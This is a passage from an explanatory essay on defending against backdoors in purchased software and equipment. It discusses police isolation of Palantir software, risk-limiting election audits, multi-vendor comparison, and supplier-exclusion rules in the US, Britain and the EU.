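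The government's plans were also less strict than Waidner's model. In the parliamentary motion *Palantir Gotham*, Goll (2025) asked how the state would prevent the first update from leaking data. The interior ministry replied that the police would check updates for backdoors with special tools, and that building security, firewalls and monitoring made a data leak "practically impossible". It did not mention a diode. Waidner had described police forces doing the maintenance themselves, but the ministry expected to bring in the vendor's specialists occasionally for maintenance or training, under police supervision and without access to operational data.

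Waidner told the committee that he did not know how Baden-Württemberg would set up its system. His testimony is good evidence that a police force can stop software from sending data out over a network, but not that Baden-Württemberg's police have done so. An outsider could check much of this by inspecting the cables, the diode and the visitors' log, without reading any Palantir code.

### Elections that do not have to trust the software

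Isolating a voting machine does not stop it from miscounting. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, proposed a different requirement, called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election outcome. A system can meet this requirement even if its software contains a backdoor, as long as officials can discover a wrong outcome by some other means.

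The usual means is a paper ballot that the voter has checked. Officials can then audit a random sample by eye. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%. One common method works like this:

1. The auditors start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random, read it and put it back. A vote for A multiplies the score by 1.1, which is 0.55 divided by 0.5. A vote for B multiplies it by 0.9, which is 0.45 divided by 0.5.
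3. They repeat this until the score reaches 20, and then confirm A's victory.
4. If the score stays too low, they count all the ballots by hand.

If 330 of the first 600 ballots are for A and 270 for B, the score is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the audit ends. If a backdoor had swapped the candidates' totals, a typical sample would contain 270 votes for A and 330 for B. The score would then be about 0.0001, and the auditors would eventually count every ballot.

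The threshold of 20 limits the chance of confirming a wrong winner to 5%, regardless of how the machines work or who made them. If the true result were a tie, the two multipliers would be equally likely. Their average is 1, so the score would not tend to grow, and a theorem in probability limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%. If A had lost, the chance would be even smaller.

The number of ballots the auditors need to check depends mainly on the margin. They need about 600 on average when the vote is 55% to 45%, but about 15,000 when it is 51% to 49%. The audit also assumes that nobody has tampered with the stored ballots and that the ballots record what voters wanted. The second assumption is doubtful when a machine prints the ballot. In a mock election run by University of Michigan researchers, machines changed one vote on every printout, and when voters were given no prompting, only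 about 7% reported the error to a poll worker.

Few other products leave such a convenient record. Many attacks also require falsifying far fewer results than rigging an election does, so a random sample is less likely to expose them.

### Comparing products from different suppliers

If there is no independent record to check a result against, a buyer can create one by running a second supplier's product on the same input. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong. With three products, the buyer can continue with the answer that two of them give.

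How well this works depends on whether the products fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in 1986 with 27 versions of a program that students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran every version on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of them, far more than independent failures would have produced. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

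Besides any habits their programmers share, many commercial products contain the same open-source libraries and chips. Suppose each of two products has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor that falsifies a certain result. If the backdoors are independent, the chance that both products have one is 0.25%, and comparing their results might still expose the backdoors unless both gave the same false answer. If a library that both products use also has a 1% chance of containing such a backdoor, the chance that both are affected rises to about 1.25%. Most of that risk comes from the shared library, so a buyer should ask suppliers what their products contain.

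Comparison doesn't help against leaks, and it can make them more likely. If two products hold the secret data and either could send it out, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is almost 10%. Two firewalls from different suppliers, one behind the other, make leaks less likely because data has to pass both to escape.

A network operator can also divide its equipment between suppliers so that no single supplier could shut down the whole network. Portugal Global's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* reports that new EU guidance recommends using multiple vendors. Britain tried a version of this in January 2020, when it barred high-risk vendors from the core of mobile networks and limited them to 35% of the outer part, which connects to customers' phones. Six months later it decided to remove Huawei from 5G altogether.

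### Rules that exclude suppliers

The newest American rule covers the electricity grid. President Trump's order of 26 August 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), warns that foreign equipment might have "digital backdoors built into their systems", but does not allege that anyone has found one. The order bans a purchase only if the energy secretary determines that it involves a company under the control or jurisdiction of a covered foreign government and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The covered governments include those under American arms embargoes, such as China's and Russia's.

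The order covers components, software and remote access as well as finished machines. McConnell (2026), in *Executive Order 14421*, gives the example of a protective relay, a device that disconnects a faulty power line. The government could prohibit the relay because of who wrote its software, even if that software is up to date and has a valid signature. McConnell works for Finite State, which sells software analysis and so has an interest in stressing how little utilities know about their equipment.

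Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate a vendor and restrict how phone companies use its products, if this is necessary for national security and proportionate. The minister may consider who owns the vendor and whether a foreign state could influence it, but also the quality and security of its products, so technical findings can count.

The EU is still negotiating its rules. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed that it be allowed to designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns. Suppliers controlled by those countries could then lose access to public contracts, and operators might have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). The draft addresses what it calls non-technical risks. According to Cullen International's *Revised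 Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), these include the likelihood that a foreign country could influence a supplier to build concealed vulnerabilities into its products.

In late November, EU governments reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries, fearing Chinese retaliation. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, writes that regulators will instead assess individual companies and can still ban or remove their equipment. Huawei could therefore still be excluded, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

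| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Equipment for power stations and high-voltage lines | Equipment and services for public telecoms networks | Digital technology in critical sectors |
| Main test | Link to a covered foreign government, plus undue or unacceptable risk | National security, judged from both product and vendor | Risk that a foreign state could influence the supplier |
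| Equipment already in use | The government may order owners to isolate, monitor or remove it | Operators must remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027 | Operators would have up to 36 months to remove it from key parts of mobile networks |
| Position in early December 2026 | Signed, with detailed rules due around 24 December | In force | Proposal |

### The case for exclusion

Excluding a suspect supplier works without anyone having to find a backdoor, and it also covers that supplier's future updates. Suppose officials think the supplier's product has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor and a rival's has a 2% chance. Passing a test that catches 5% of hidden backdoors would lower the suspect product's chance only to 9.5%, so switching to the rival would reduce the risk far more than testing.

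Testing is also slow. McConnell notes that the US Energy Department's programme for analysing grid equipment examines only tens of components a year, and only with the manufacturers' consent. Checking who owns a company is easier than analysing everything it sells, though tracing every component inside a product may not be easier.

The argument is strongest for equipment that a buyer can neither isolate nor check afterwards. A mobile network has to communicate with the outside world, and eavesdropping on it produces no wrong result for anyone to notice.

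### The case against exclusion

Replacing equipment is expensive. In July 2020 the British government estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. If the restrictions lowered the chance of a damaging backdoor by eight percentage points, as in the example above, they would be worth £2 billion only if such a backdoor would do more than £25 billion of damage. Damage on that scale is conceivable for a national network, but nobody can measure the probabilities.

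The companies that have to replace equipment make the same complaint. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reports that the heads of 17 European telecoms operators warned that removing high-risk equipment could use up the money they need for 5G and 6G. The Chinese state owns that newspaper, and the operators have an interest in low costs, but replacing equipment does cost them money. In the United States, Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that the grid order does not specify whether projects that had to remove and replace equipment would receive any relief.

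The country of origin of software and digital products may also be difficult to determine, and manufacturers want clearer rules for them, according to *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026). *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry representatives supported the aim of securing the grid but thought the restrictions should depend on what equipment can do, not where it comes from. They have a point, since a transformer with no electronics is a much smaller risk than an inverter that its maker can control over the internet.

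Domestic and friendly suppliers can hide backdoors too. If the analysts are right about Newag's trains, a Polish manufacturer locked out Polish railways. Dual_EC came from an American agency and went into American products. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which probably trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. The American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read the messages. No rule about origin would have kept out SolarWinds, an American company whose update carried a backdoor that foreign intruders had planted.

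Exclusion can also leave buyers with too few suppliers. Without Huawei, British mobile operators depend mainly on Ericsson and Nokia, which makes it harder to follow the advice to use several vendors. A supplier that expects to be excluded whatever a review finds also has less reason to open its code to reviewers. The American order could avoid that problem, because it lets the energy secretary exempt pre-qualified vendors and approve purchases subject to protective measures. It does not specify whether independent testing will count towards qualification.

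Baden-Württemberg chose to isolate Palantir's software and plans to use it for about five years while European companies develop a replacement. Waidner thought they could develop one, but that it would cost well over the low tens of millions of euros. He recalled that the German company secunet had announced such a product and then dropped it because no public buyer would commit to using it. If a replacement arrives, the police will have no more proof that it is free of backdoors than they had for Palantir's software, so they will have reason to isolate it too.
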